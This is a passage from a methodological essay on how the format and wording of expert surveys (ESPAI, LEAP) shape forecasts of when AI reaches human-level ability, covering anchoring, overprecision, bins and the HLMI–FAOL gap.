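| Format | 156.25 | 12.5% | 0.120 | 15% |
| Total | 1,250 | 100% | 0.824 | 100% |

In log years, the format row contains the whole effect of the format, and the other two rows are the same as they were for A and B alone. In plain years, the format row contains only the shift in the mean. It does not include the rise in average individual uncertainty from 212.5 to 531.25, which the format also caused. An analyst who works in years should therefore publish the split for each format as well as the combined one.

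The within share is easiest to interpret if the analyst leaves the format component out of the denominator. In this example, the share is then 49% in years and 32% in log years, the same as for A and B alone. The analyst can report the format component separately, both in squared years and as the gap between the two means, which is the form most readers will understand.

Two random groups will also differ somewhat by chance. If the means within each format have variance s² and each group has n people, chance adds about s²/(2n) to the format component. With a variance of 225 and 25 people in each group, that is 4.5 squared years, which the analyst should subtract. With 857 in each group, half the number who answered the HLMI question in 2023, it is about 0.1, which is negligible. Bootstrapping within each format gives a confidence interval for the corrected figure.

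Even after this correction, the format component measures only the average effect. If the fixed-years format shifted half the respondents' forecasts by 40 years and did not change the rest, the average shift would still be 20 years and the format component would still be 100. The difference in how people responded to the format would count as disagreement within the fixed-years group. To measure that difference, a survey would have to ask the same people in both formats, perhaps a few weeks apart, and ask other people twice in the same format to see how much answers change anyway.

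The format effect may be more than a measurement error. In a footnote to its reanalysis, AI Impacts concedes that purists might call expert opinion undefined or unstable instead of saying that experts disagree. Someone who would answer 2040 to one question and 2057 to the other may have no settled date for either format to distort. If so, the official planning a retraining program would still face part of the spread even if all the experts agreed, because the date they agreed on would depend on how she asked for it.

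### Why the formats give different answers

Nobody has established the cause. Zhang and colleagues leave it to future research, and the ESPAI papers document the effect without testing an explanation. The first ESPAI paper reports that forecasting researchers had already documented differences between the two formats. However, AI Impacts' *Chance date bias*, a short page on the effect, calls the evidence modest and says that its staff had not seen the bias elsewhere. It also says that workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, showed the same pattern when AI Impacts tried out the 2016 questions on them, so the cause is probably not specific to AI researchers.

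The published medians for FAOL count against one possible explanation for the difference between formats, that respondents take the years on offer as a hint about the relevant period and spread their probabilities across the scale. Spreading should raise the probabilities of remote events, so the fixed-years answers should imply earlier dates for FAOL than the other group's answers. They implied later dates, and the medians of 0%, 2% and 10% use very little of the scale. The 2023 medians for HLMI, an evenly spaced 10%, 30% and 50%, are consistent with spreading.

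Reluctance to give extreme probabilities is an explanation with the same problem. It might explain why the median for truck drivers in 2016 was only 75% at 20 years, when the group asked for dates had already reached 90%. But for remote events, people who avoid extremes should write 5% when they mean 0%, which would again make the fixed-years answers earlier. Respondents also don't always avoid extremes. At least half of those who gave probabilities for FAOL wrote 0% for the next 10 years, and more than a quarter of respondents gave 100% for retail salespeople by 2073.

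Anchoring fits the results better. A respondent who anchors settles on a first answer and then adjusts too little for the next ones. Both formats start at the low end, with the 10% date or the nearest year, so too little adjustment makes the later dates too early in one format and the later probabilities too low in the other. Forecasts given as dates would therefore put AI milestones sooner than forecasts given as probabilities, as they do in the surveys. The gap should also grow along the curve, as it does for truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons. But anchoring on one's own first answer can't be the whole explanation, because in 2023 the two groups already differed by a factor of two at the 10% point for HLMI. Researchers could test for anchoring by asking a random half of each group to start from the 90% date or the furthest year. If anchoring is responsible, the gap should shrink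 or reverse among those respondents.

Respondents may also anchor on the years in the question. The 2019 survey provides an unplanned and imperfect test of this. Its milestone questions offered 1, 5 and 10 years, whereas the 2016 survey had offered 10, 20 and 50. Researchers' forecasts moved earlier for 13 of 18 milestones, and the date for an AI-written bestseller moved by almost 25 years. Repeat respondents who gave dates were offered the same probabilities as before, and their forecasts moved later (p = 0.041). This difference is consistent with anchoring, but the repeat panel was small and three years had passed. The 2019 survey also asked when a milestone would be achieved and made public, not when it would become feasible, which would itself make dates later. A clean test would offer different years to random groups in the same survey.

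Some people may misread the fixed-years question, taking "within 20 years" to mean between 10 and 20 years from now. If they believe the cumulative chances are 10%, 30% and 60%, they would answer 10%, 20% and 30%, which looks valid but implies a later date. In 2023, 196 participants gave probabilities that fell over time on at least one question, and 7 of them also had fixed-years answers that added up to 100%, as probabilities for separate periods might. Grace and colleagues removed these answers, but they could not detect misreadings that produced rising numbers. Misreading is unlikely to explain most of the gap, since the 2016 medians for truck drivers, 50%, 75% and 95%, add up to far more than 100%. A survey could check for it by showing respondents their answers as a curve and asking them to confirm it.

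### Which format is more accurate

The ESPAI papers give the two formats equal weight in the combined forecast because their authors do not know which is more accurate. Forecasts of HLMI can't be checked until it arrives or the forecast horizons pass, so evidence about accuracy has to come from the 32 narrower milestones in the 2016 survey, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song.

Levermore (2023), of the research organization Rethink Priorities, scored the forecasts most directly, in a blog post. He took the median 10%, 50% and 90% dates for each milestone and judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened by February 2023. He computed a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the milestone happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and the median expert scored 0.21, compared with 0.25 for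 a forecaster who always said 50%.

This scoring covers only the people who gave dates. The shortest horizon in the fixed-years group was 10 years, which had not passed, so that group had no forecasts to score. When Levermore made every predicted wait 1.5 times as long, the score worsened to about 0.27, and when he divided every wait by 1.5, it worsened to 0.29. Fixed-years answers are usually later, but the result for longer waits is a weak test of them because of how he rounded probabilities. If a milestone had a 10% date of 3 years and a 50% date of 10, he treated the probability at the scoring date as 10%, though it should have been higher. The rounded probabilities imply about 7 successes, while Levermore's own reading of the forecasts implied 9, and moving the dates later lowers the probabilities further.

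A score of 0.21 is also less impressive than it looks, because a forecaster who gave every milestone a 31% chance, the share that came true, would have scored 0.215. Nobody could have known that share in 2016, so the experts deserve some credit for the overall pace they expected. But their scores are little evidence that they could tell which milestones would come first. Levermore saw more skill in the forecasts, because the score worsened to 0.31 when he shuffled them among the milestones, but that figure comes from a single shuffle.

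Levermore also doubts that the format effect is consistent for the narrow milestones. In a sample of ten milestones, the fixed-years answers were later for five, the same for three and earlier for two. Five against two is weak evidence in either direction, since seven tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven 45% of the time. For a top-40 song, people asked for dates put the 50% point at 10 years, while people asked for probabilities gave a median chance of 27.5% within 10 years. Each milestone had only about 24 to 52 respondents across both formats, so these medians are noisy.

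The 10-year forecasts reached their deadline in mid-2026, so the two formats can be compared directly. The result will depend heavily on the milestones where their forecasts differ. For 15 of the 32 milestones, the median 50% date was exactly 10 years away, so the people who gave dates will score 0.25 on each whatever happened. On the top-40 song, the 27.5% forecast scores 0.08 if the milestone was not feasible in time and 0.53 if it was. The outcomes are also related, because one advance in language models can make several writing and question-answering milestones feasible at once. If AI progresses faster than most researchers expected, the format that produced earlier dates will score better on many milestones together, even if it records researchers' beliefs less accurately.

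The result will also depend on who judges whether the milestones have been met. Zhang and colleagues counted two of the 2016 milestones, winning at poker and beating professional testers at all Atari games, as achieved by January 2022. Thirteen months later Levermore counted ten, but he did not include the Atari milestone. A stricter judge will tend to favor the format that produces later forecasts, so a fair comparison needs criteria fixed before anyone looks at the forecasts.

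The 2019 survey allows an earlier comparison because all its five-year forecasts had reached their end dates by March 2025, and its researchers worded the milestones so that outsiders could check them. It collected an average of 36.5 forecasts per milestone across both formats, or roughly 18 per format.

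## Choosing percentiles, bins and response scales

ESPAI respondents who answer with dates give one each for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. The EEAI survey uses the same three percentiles, while LEAP asks its panel for the 25th, 50th and 75th. A survey can also ask for a single interval, or ask respondents to divide 100% among a set of bins, as surveys of professional economic forecasters do. These choices determine how much of the spread in a person's forecast the survey records and how much the analyst has to fill in. They also change the spread itself, because people express more certainty in some formats than in others.

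### What each format records

Suppose Ana answers in all four formats without changing her mind, and that her curve ends in 2100.

| Format | Ana's answer | What the analyst must supply |
|---|---|---|
| 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles | 2030, 2040, 2070 | The outer tenth at each end |
| 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles | 2034, 2040, 2059 | The outer quarter at each end |
| One 80% interval | 2030 to 2070, or 2026 to mid-2062 | Her median, and how the other 20% divides between early and late |
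| Bins with edges at 2030, 2040 and 2070 | 10%, 40%, 40%, 10% | Where the probability lies within each bin, and where the last bin ends |

Both of Ana's 80% intervals are correct. The one from 2030 to 2070 leaves 10% of her probability on each side, and the one from 2026 to mid-2062 is the shortest that holds 80% of it. An analyst who can't tell which kind she meant may misplace her whole forecast, so asking separately for her 10th and 90th percentiles is safer.

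Quartiles leave half of the probability outside the outermost answers, compared with a fifth for the 10th and 90th percentiles. This affects the variance most. With Ana's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, moving the end of her curve from 2100 to 2200 raised her standard deviation from 17 to 32 years. With only her quartiles, joined by straight lines in the same way, the same change raises it from 20 to 45 years.

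The interquartile range comes directly from LEAP's questions. In one example from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, experts forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. Their median answer was 9% for the 25th percentile and 18% for the 50th. The lower quartile needs no fitted curve, but these answers don't show whether the same experts would have put their 10th percentile at 7% or at 3%.

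Bins record the same kind of information as a fixed-years question, since adding up their probabilities gives points on the CDF. They also prevent cumulative probabilities from falling over time, because each period has its own bin and the bins must add up to 100%. The question can also include a bin for "never".

The standard deviation is again a problem because it depends on how the analyst closes the open-ended bins. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) avoid this in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* by using the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure wealth inequality. It is 0 when every bin has the same probability and 1 when a single bin has all of it. Ana's four bins give 0.4. Like entropy, the coefficient ignores the distance between bins. It would still be 0.4 if she put 40% in each of the two outer bins and 10% in each of the two inner ones, even though the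 dates she considered likely would be much further apart.

### Why stated intervals are too narrow

People's 90% intervals should contain the truth 90% of the time, but Soll and his co-authors report rates as low as 50% in some research. Psychologists call this excess certainty overprecision, and its size depends on the question.

Early studies of format, including Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson (1999), compared intervals with one-sided questions, such as how likely it is that Burma has more than 10 million inhabitants. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, made a closer comparison by using the same intervals in both formats. Twenty students produced intervals for the populations of randomly chosen countries, 40 at each of three levels of certainty (50%, 75% and 100%). Another 20 students judged how likely each of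 these intervals was to contain the true figure.

The students who judged intervals were still overconfident, by about 10 percentage points on average, but significantly less than the students who had produced them. When they then produced intervals of their own, their overconfidence rose to about the same level as the first group's, so the difference came from the task rather than from who was in each group.

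Hansson and colleagues attribute the effect to the small number of cases people can recall. Suppose a student remembers the populations of four other Asian countries and treats them as typical. When asked for the probability that Burma's population falls in a given range, she reports the fraction of the four that fall in it, which is about right on average. When asked for a range that is certain to contain Burma's population, she goes from the smallest of the four to the largest. But a fifth country chosen at random is equally likely to have any rank among the five, so her "100%" interval is right only 60% of the time and misses whenever that country is the smallest or largest.

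In the same model, a 50% interval drawn from four cases contains the true value 34% of the time. That is 16 points too low, compared with 40 points for the 100% interval, which is a reason to prefer quartiles to more extreme percentiles. The model may not apply to AI timelines, since there are no past arrivals of HLMI to recall. But experts may draw on a few imagined scenarios or the histories of other technologies, and a small sample of those would have the same effect.

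Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective probability intervals*, report two further experiments in which overconfidence almost disappeared when people evaluated intervals instead of producing them. They used this finding to design a procedure in which the respondent judges the probability of a proposed interval, then sees a narrower one if that probability is above the target or a wider one if it is below, until the judged probability matches the target. People became overconfident again when they went back to producing intervals.

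Similarly, one of ESPAI's two formats has respondents produce dates, and the other has them judge dates already chosen. This research suggests that respondents who produce dates should give narrower distributions. In 2023 their distributions were narrower in years, but about as wide as the other group's on a logarithmic scale.

Smaller changes to the interval question help less. Soll and Klayman (2004) reduced overprecision only modestly by asking for the low end and the high end in separate questions. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* compares participants who gave their best estimate before constructing an interval with participants who gave it afterwards, and reports no difference in the calibration of their intervals. If AI experts are similar, changing when a survey asks for the median will do little to improve calibration.

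### Bins that cover the whole range

*A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) tested whether people become less overconfident when they have to consider every possible answer. Participants saw the full range divided into bins and gave each bin a probability. The researchers then built a 90% interval by starting from the most probable bin and adding its neighbors until the total probability reached 90%.

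In the first experiment, 103 Pittsburgh residents used three formats to forecast the city's high temperature a month ahead. In the third, 334 people estimated when 16 American presidents were first elected, using intervals for half of the presidents and bins for the other half.

| Quantity | Format | 90% intervals that contained the truth | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | One interval | 74% | 24°F |
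| Temperature | 5th and 95th percentiles | 74% | 33°F |
| Temperature | Nine bins | 88% | 32°F |
| Election year | One interval | 54% | 18 years |
| Election year | Ten decades | 77% | 36 years |

The temperature result is weaker than it looks because the actual temperatures were all between 67°F and 73°F, near the middle of the scale, so anyone who spread probability over the central bins did well. The election years were spread across the century, and bins still doubled the width of the intervals and raised their accuracy. Some of that widening came from the size of the bins. A participant certain of 1932 could write a one-year interval when not using bins, but with bins she could only give 100% to the 1930s, which the calculation turned into a nine-year interval.

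Bins also seem to have changed how people thought. Participants who had already used bins for eight presidents gave ordinary intervals averaging 21 years wide, compared with 16 years for those who had not yet seen bins. A timeline survey could use this effect by asking for bins before percentiles. But an early bin question may also widen the answers to later questions, which would complicate comparisons with other surveys.

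The temperature forecasts also show that variance can be a misleading measure of uncertainty. Separate percentiles and bins gave nearly the same average width, but the widths from percentiles varied much more between people, partly because eight participants gave very distant values. If variance is proportional to the square of the width, average individual uncertainty was about 39% higher with percentiles than with bins, yet the percentile intervals missed more often. This can happen because a few very wide answers raise the average without widening other people's intervals that are too narrow.

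Bins do not remove overprecision either. Soll and his co-authors used them in three experiments on quantities that have real distributions, such as commuting times and house prices. One question asked how long a randomly chosen full-time worker from Philadelphia would take to get to work. Participants' distributions were roughly as spread out as the real ones, but they should have been wider because participants were also unsure what the real distributions were. Participants were aware of this but did not widen their answers enough to allow for it. HLMI will arrive only once, so experts have no record of past arrivals to consult, and this kind of ignorance probably makes up much of their uncertainty about its date.

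### The pull toward equal probabilities

The way a question divides the future into bins can influence the answer. Someone who knows nothing about K possible outcomes might give each a probability of 1/K, and people who know more still lean toward equal probabilities. As a result, the probability they give to a period depends on how many bins it is divided into, an effect called partition dependence. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* cites Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) for evidence of this bias, and reports two studies that found it even when people could give a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number.

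*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a stated probability as a mixture of the person's support for an event and a prior belief that does not depend on the evidence. If that prior treats all bins as equally likely and has weight w, then

stated probability = (1 − w) × opinion + w × 1/K

Suppose w is 30% and Ana answers one of two questionnaires. The first has four bins, ending with "2070 or later". The second splits that last bin into three. Ana thinks there is no chance of arrival after 2100.

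| Period | Ana's opinion | Four bins | Six bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2030 | 10% | 14.5% | 12% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 40% | 35.5% | 33% |
| 2040 to 2070 | 40% | 35.5% | 33% |
| 2070 to 2100 | 10% | 14.5% | 12% |
| 2100 to 2150 | 0% | No separate bin | 5% |
| 2150 to 2200 | 0% | No separate bin | 5% |
| Median | 2040 | 2040 | 2045 |
| Standard deviation | 17 years | 19 years | 37 years |

The standard deviations assume that probability is spread evenly within each bin and that the four-bin scale ends in 2100. Splitting the later years moves Ana's median by five years and nearly doubles her standard deviation. Measured disagreement falls if every respondent gives the same 30% weight to equal probabilities, because the gaps between their means shrink to 70% of their true size and the variance of the means to 49%. Bins that extend far into the future can therefore raise the share of variance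 that lies within respondents, both by widening each person's distribution and by making people look more alike.

A survey can measure the pull by giving each questionnaire to a random half of its sample. If everyone answered as Ana does, the years after 2070 would receive 14.5% in the four-bin half and 22% in the six-bin half. In the model, this 7.5-point difference equals w × (3/6 − 1/4), or w/4, so w is 30%. The analyst can then recover the average opinion by subtracting w/K from each average answer and dividing by 1 − w. For the first of the six bins, this gives (12% − 5%) ÷ 0.7, or 10%. If answers for the late years had a standard deviation of 15 points, 300 people in each half would be enough to estimate w to within about 10 points.

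The pull toward equal probabilities may be weak for familiar quantities. In their second experiment, Haran and colleagues asked 92 online workers to forecast the temperature in Washington, DC, using randomly assigned bins. Some scales covered 100 degrees between their end bins and others covered 200. Among people with 10-degree bins, the average 90% interval was 33.4 degrees wide on the shorter scale and 33.5 on the longer one. A strong pull would have made the intervals wider on the longer scale.

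The size of the bins mattered more. People offered 20 bins gave some probability to 6.4 of them on average, compared with 4.2 for people offered 10. Halving the bin size therefore increased the number used by about half instead of doubling it, so the forecasts covered a narrower range. Even so, 74% of the intervals from bins contained the actual temperature, compared with 29% of the intervals from 24 people who each gave just one.

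AI experts have much less basis for ruling out decades than most people have for ruling out most temperatures in Washington, so they may rely more on the bins they are given. ESPAI's very low probabilities for full automation of labor suggest that experts don't always rely on bins, but those respondents judged one horizon at a time and never saw a set of bins side by side.

LEAP's first surveys included two questions that asked experts to divide 100% among visible categories. In one, about progress by 2030, experts gave an average of 28% to the slow scenario and 23% to the rapid one, leaving 49% for the moderate one. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that even the slow scenario involves considerable progress and that respondents had no lower option. A co-author of the LEAP report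 replied that respondents were choosing the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. On that reading the categories cover every outcome, but partition dependence remains. Adding a near-standstill scenario would lower each category's share under an equal split from 33% to 25%, and showing the extra scenario to a random half of the panel could test whether it changes the other answers.

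### Percentages or "1 in X"

The same post describes a much larger effect, on very small probabilities. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people about the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of other events, such as being struck by lightning. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. The post does not identify the respondents, so the result is not evidence of what AI experts believe about extinction.

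The comparison also changed both the response scale and whether respondents saw examples. The "1 in X" form makes it easy to express tiny probabilities, while someone filling in a percentage may never think of going below 1%. Separately, the list of rare events could have led respondents to place extinction among them. Separating the two effects would take four groups, with each scale shown both with and without examples.

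For most timeline questions, the choice of scale should matter less, because a respondent can express a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040 equally well as "1 in 2". But it matters for the earliest years and for milestones that respondents consider remote. Two experts who put the chance of full automation within ten years at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million would probably both write 0%, which hides a thousandfold disagreement. This difference adds almost nothing to the variance of their probabilities, but someone preparing for an unlikely early arrival would want to know about it.

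Examples can also influence ordinary forecasts. Before LEAP's experts forecast the share of work hours that AI would assist, they saw a baseline of 2%. This figure came from an early version of a paper whose later version implied about 4.1%. If the experts reasoned in multiples of the baseline, the corrected figure would have raised their forecasts. A survey could test this by showing different baselines to random groups, but each baseline would have to be defensible.

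LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid progress asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, so the answers are expected vote shares, not probabilities. An expert who expects 30% of panelists to choose the slow scenario should answer 30% whether she is 51% or 99% sure of that figure, so an analyst cannot use the answers to measure individual uncertainty. The Forecasting Research Institute at first presented the averages as probabilities, and changed the wording after critics pointed out the difference.

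### Choosing a format for AI experts

A single interval is quick to answer but is the weakest option, because it produced the narrowest ranges in the experiments and does not locate the median. Quartiles suit a survey that will report the middle half of each person's forecast. The 10th and 90th percentiles are better for estimating variance because they require less extrapolation, but they depend on people's judgment of extremes, which may be poor. Bins are worth the extra time for an important question if the analyst can vary the bin edges between random groups. They produced the best-calibrated intervals in these experiments, and an analyst can estimate any percentile from one set of answers.

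These recommendations rest on studies in which students, online workers and Pittsburgh residents answered questions whose answers were already known or soon would be. AI experts may behave differently, and nobody can yet check their HLMI intervals against the outcome. Comparing the existing LEAP and EEAI surveys won't isolate the effect of the percentiles they use, because the surveys also differ in their respondents and questions.

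LEAP could test this directly by randomly assigning a third of its panel to quartiles, a third to the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and a third to bins. With 339 experts, each group would have 113 members, enough to detect a doubling of the average width but not a 10% difference, if their answers varied as much as those about presidents.

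## Wording the event to be forecast

Well-chosen percentiles or bins help little if respondents have different events in mind. ESPAI describes human-level AI in two ways that seem to cover nearly the same event, yet in its 2023 results the average curve reached 50% in 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and in 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL).

### Tasks or occupations

The table sets out the two questions as Grace and colleagues report them.

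| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| What machines must do | "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | Be possible to build, for each occupation, so as to do it better and at lower cost than people |
| What to ignore | Any intrinsic advantage of being human, as in jury service | The same |
| Feasibility or adoption | "Think feasibility, not adoption" | The same |
| Assumption about science | It continues without major negative disruption | None |
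| Questions just before | None on particular occupations | Four occupations, then one the respondent expects to be among the last |
| 10% date | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% date | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% date in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

Forecasts in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys put FAOL more than sixty years after HLMI, although it should come no later. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one complex task, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The FAOL wording even looks slightly easier to satisfy, since it only requires that the machines could be built. The gap appears in both answer formats, so the format can't explain it.

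Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. They write that it is a framing effect if the two terms refer to the same event, but that the relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable. That debate is mostly about what respondents take "task" to mean. HLMI covers every task, including running a shift, so someone who thinks a machine could do each of a nurse's tasks but not run a shift is using "task" more narrowly than the definition does.

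### Four possible explanations

Grace and colleagues suggest four possible reasons the answers differed: an expected disruption to science, physical work, adoption, and the effect of thinking about particular jobs. Other answers in the survey help test each one.

The risk that a war or other disaster will stop progress seems unlikely to be the only reason FAOL gets lower probabilities than HLMI. Among people who gave probabilities, the average chance within 10 years was 18.3% for HLMI and 6.0% for FAOL, according to the reanalysis by AI Impacts. If both groups held the same views about AI, disaster would need about a 67% chance of preventing automation within 10 years to explain that difference. The averages for 20 years, 34.7% and 12.3%, imply about 65%. Researchers would therefore have to think that science will probably collapse by 2033 and that the following decade adds no further risk.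 The FAOL group's other answers also count against this explanation. On a question that made no assumption about science, the group's median chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2073 was 90%.

Respondents' answers don't seem to support the alternative explanation that they picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". If they did, they should expect manual jobs to delay FAOL. But when asked for a job likely to be among the last automated, they most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers) and the sciences (77), followed by healthcare practitioners (56) and management (49). Physical tasks also didn't have the latest forecast dates among the survey's 39 tasks. Wiring a new house had a 50% date 17 years away, compared with 19 years for writing a high-quality machine learning paper and 22 for proving theorems fit for top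 journals.

A third possibility is that people ignored the instruction and forecast when employers would adopt the machines. They don't seem to have done this for single occupations, which have the same definition of automation. Most of those who gave dates thought there was at least an even chance that retail salespeople would be automated within 20 years, which would be fast if they meant that machines would actually replace every one. But "full automation of labor", in the next question, sounds like a description of a whole economy, so they may have switched to forecasting adoption there, and the published answers can't rule this out.

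Thinking about particular jobs best explains the results. FAOL arrives only when machines can do the hardest job, and respondents have just had to name a candidate for it. People answering the HLMI question get no such prompt, and their forecasts suggest that many don't look for the hardest task. HLMI's 50% date was 24 years away, only two years after the date for proving top-journal theorems, leaving very little time for everything else. If this explanation is right, respondents consider the HLMI forecast less carefully than the FAOL one. But naming the last job can't be the whole cause. In 2016, among people who gave dates, the median 50% point was 50 years away for AI researchers and 40 for HLMI, so the forecast for a single occupation was later than the forecast for "every task".

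An experiment could separate these causes by randomly varying whether the question mentions tasks or occupations, whether it assumes that science continues, and whether questions about particular jobs come first. The two questions received 2,488 answers in 2023, enough for about 311 for each of the eight resulting versions. Until someone runs this experiment, merging the HLMI and FAOL answers into one curve, as AI Impacts' reanalysis does, gives a single date without explaining the gap between them.

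### When respondents answer different questions

Experts with the same opinions will give different answers if they read the question differently. Suppose every expert believes that full automation will become feasible in about 30 years and that employers will adopt it in about 60, with a standard deviation of 15 years for each estimate. Half of them take the question to be about feasibility and half about adoption. Their means differ by 30 years, so the formula used earlier for two answer formats gives a disagreement of 30²/4, or 225 squared years. Individual uncertainty is 15², also 225, so the within share is 50%, although it should be 100% because the experts all have the same opinions.

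Even a small minority can add a lot of apparent disagreement. If one expert in ten has adoption in mind, the apparent disagreement is 0.1 × 0.9 × 900, or 81 squared years, and the within share is only 74%.

Some respondents will notice the ambiguity and allow for it. If every expert gave equal weight to feasibility and adoption, each person's variance would be 450 and there would be no disagreement. The total variance would be the same as when half the group chose each meaning, but all of it would count as individual uncertainty. Ambiguous wording can therefore raise or lower the within share.

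The analyst knows which answer format each expert received but has to find out how each one interpreted the event, for example by asking afterwards whether a machine that exists but that no employer uses would count. The analyst can then group experts by their answers and estimate how much of the variance in forecasts comes from differences in interpretation, just as grouping them by format shows how much comes from format.

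### The two clusters of FAOL forecasts

Differences in how respondents read the question might explain an odd pattern in the FAOL forecasts. AI Impacts used the curve fitted to each respondent's answers to find the probability at several years. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority were very low. For 2080 and 2100, one big cluster was near 0 and another near 1, and AI Impacts called opinion "extremely polarised". The HLMI curves did not split strongly at any year.

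The clusters partly reflect the method, because nobody answered a question about 2080 or 2100. People who gave probabilities were asked about years up to 2073, and no more than about 15% of them gave FAOL more than a 60% chance by then. Among people who gave dates, at least 15% thought it would be 90% likely by 2058. The cluster near 1 therefore probably contains mostly people who gave dates, so some of the apparent polarization comes from the question format.

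A person can also give a probability near 0 or 1 that FAOL happens by a given year and still be unsure of the date. Someone who expects it between 2040 and 2075 will give a probability near 1 for 2090, and someone who expects it between 2110 and 2200 will give one near 0, even though each range spans decades.

Some of the split may be real disagreement. One researcher might think that machines able to do science will soon learn every other job, while another thinks a few jobs will resist automation for centuries. But if researchers were divided this way, the same two camps should appear in the HLMI answers, which came from the same population. Their absence suggests that the wording of FAOL contributes to the split. A stable disagreement could still be specific to FAOL if some researchers believe that occupations involve more than tasks.

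Another explanation is that many respondents have no settled opinion. The same person might think of FAOL one day as the next step after human-level AI and another day as the end of the last human job, and give dates a century apart. Asking the same people again after a few weeks would help test this. If the clusters were equal in size and people landed in them at random, about half would switch clusters the second time, whereas almost nobody would if opinions were settled. People who consistently misread the question would also stay in the same cluster, so the survey would also need to ask how they interpreted it.

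The clusters also affect what the 2116 date means. When many people give probabilities near 0 and many give probabilities near 1, the average passes 50% when the two groups are about the same size, even if few people think FAOL has an even chance of arriving by then.

### LEAP's question about 2030

In LEAP's first wave, in the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of the vote they expected scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress to receive. It plans to resolve the question in December 2030 by asking the panel which scenario fits best. But the first release of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reported the average answer for the rapid scenario as a 23% chance that it would happen, rather than as an expected 23% of the vote.

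titotal, who writes under that name on the Effective Altruism Forum, showed that this mixed up three questions. Suppose Dana, an expert, thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She believes that the panel will choose "rapid" with a probability of 90% if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. On a panel of 57, she expects 49 votes for "rapid" if it happens and 11 if it doesn't.

| Question | Dana's answer |
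|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is the panel to choose "rapid" as a group? | 36% |
| What share will choose "rapid", scored by squared error? | 35% |
| What share will choose "rapid", scored by absolute error? | 20% |

The answer of 36% is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2. The last two answers differ because the average of the possible vote shares minimizes expected squared error, while their median minimizes expected absolute error. LEAP uses squared error, according to titotal, so Dana should answer 35%, but few respondents are likely to work that out during a long survey whose scenario descriptions alone take up more than two pages. At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, has said that he misread the question.

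Four people with Dana's beliefs could therefore give answers 16 points apart. The middle half of the experts' actual answers for the rapid scenario ran from 10% to 30%, a range of 20 points. Different readings of the question could account for much of that range, but nobody knows how much.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* illustrates the objection with a volcano. If a survey asks what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted, the true answer will be close to 0% or 100%. The post argues that someone who gives an eruption a 51% chance should answer 100%. That answer is best under absolute error, but 51% is best under squared error. Under squared error, then, a forecast of the vote share can stand in for a probability when the panel will be unanimous and correct. That is a reasonable assumption for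 an eruption, but not for a choice between three long descriptions of AI.

### The "slow" scenario as a floor

The post's original complaint was about the lowest option, a slow scenario in which AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. The post calls this nearly artificial general intelligence (AGI) and argues that offering it as the minimum may have anchored respondents to fast progress. In a comment on titotal's article, the same critic pointed out that forecasters on the website Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. The comparison is imperfect because the Metaculus question has stricter conditions.

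The LEAP co-author who defended the question as a choice of the best match also said that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. The first release of the report summarized that scenario in one place as a plateau "at close-to-current levels".

These readings can make disagreement about the present look like disagreement about the future. If one expert thinks the slow scenario describes 2025 and another thinks it is years away, they can expect the same progress and still forecast different votes. Researchers could separate the two kinds of disagreement by first asking experts which of the listed abilities AI already has.

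### The institute's correction and defence

By early December 2025, the institute had corrected its text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. But it defended the question, mainly because the answers can be scored by counting the panelists' votes, even if people still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true.

Ezra Karger, another co-author, also argued that a panel's judgment is more useful than one person's. Even if Bob will call progress rapid whatever happens, it is useful to know how he expects his peers to vote. titotal replied that no one can tell what Bob believes about AI from his forecast of the vote alone. Someone who predicts a 50% vote for "rapid" may think rapid progress has an even chance and trust the panel to recognize it, or may think that panelists will choose at random.

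Karger added that the error does not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence. titotal called this a fair point, but noted that the question was one of only a few about AI progress in general, and that readers quote this kind of result by itself.

Being able to score the forecasts is a good reason to ask about the vote, but it doesn't justify leaving out other questions. titotal suggests asking experts for their own probability of each scenario, then for the chance that the panel will choose it, and then for the share who will agree if it happens. The survey would also need to ask for percentiles to measure each expert's uncertainty about the vote. LEAP's usual quartiles would miss Dana's uncertainty, because her 25th and 75th percentiles are both about 20%. Her 90th percentile, 86%, would show that she sees a real chance of a very different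 result.

### Asking whether, then when

For its later question about AGI, in the wave of April and May 2026, LEAP asked panelists directly for the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Panelists then gave the year in which they expected this to happen, assuming that it does.

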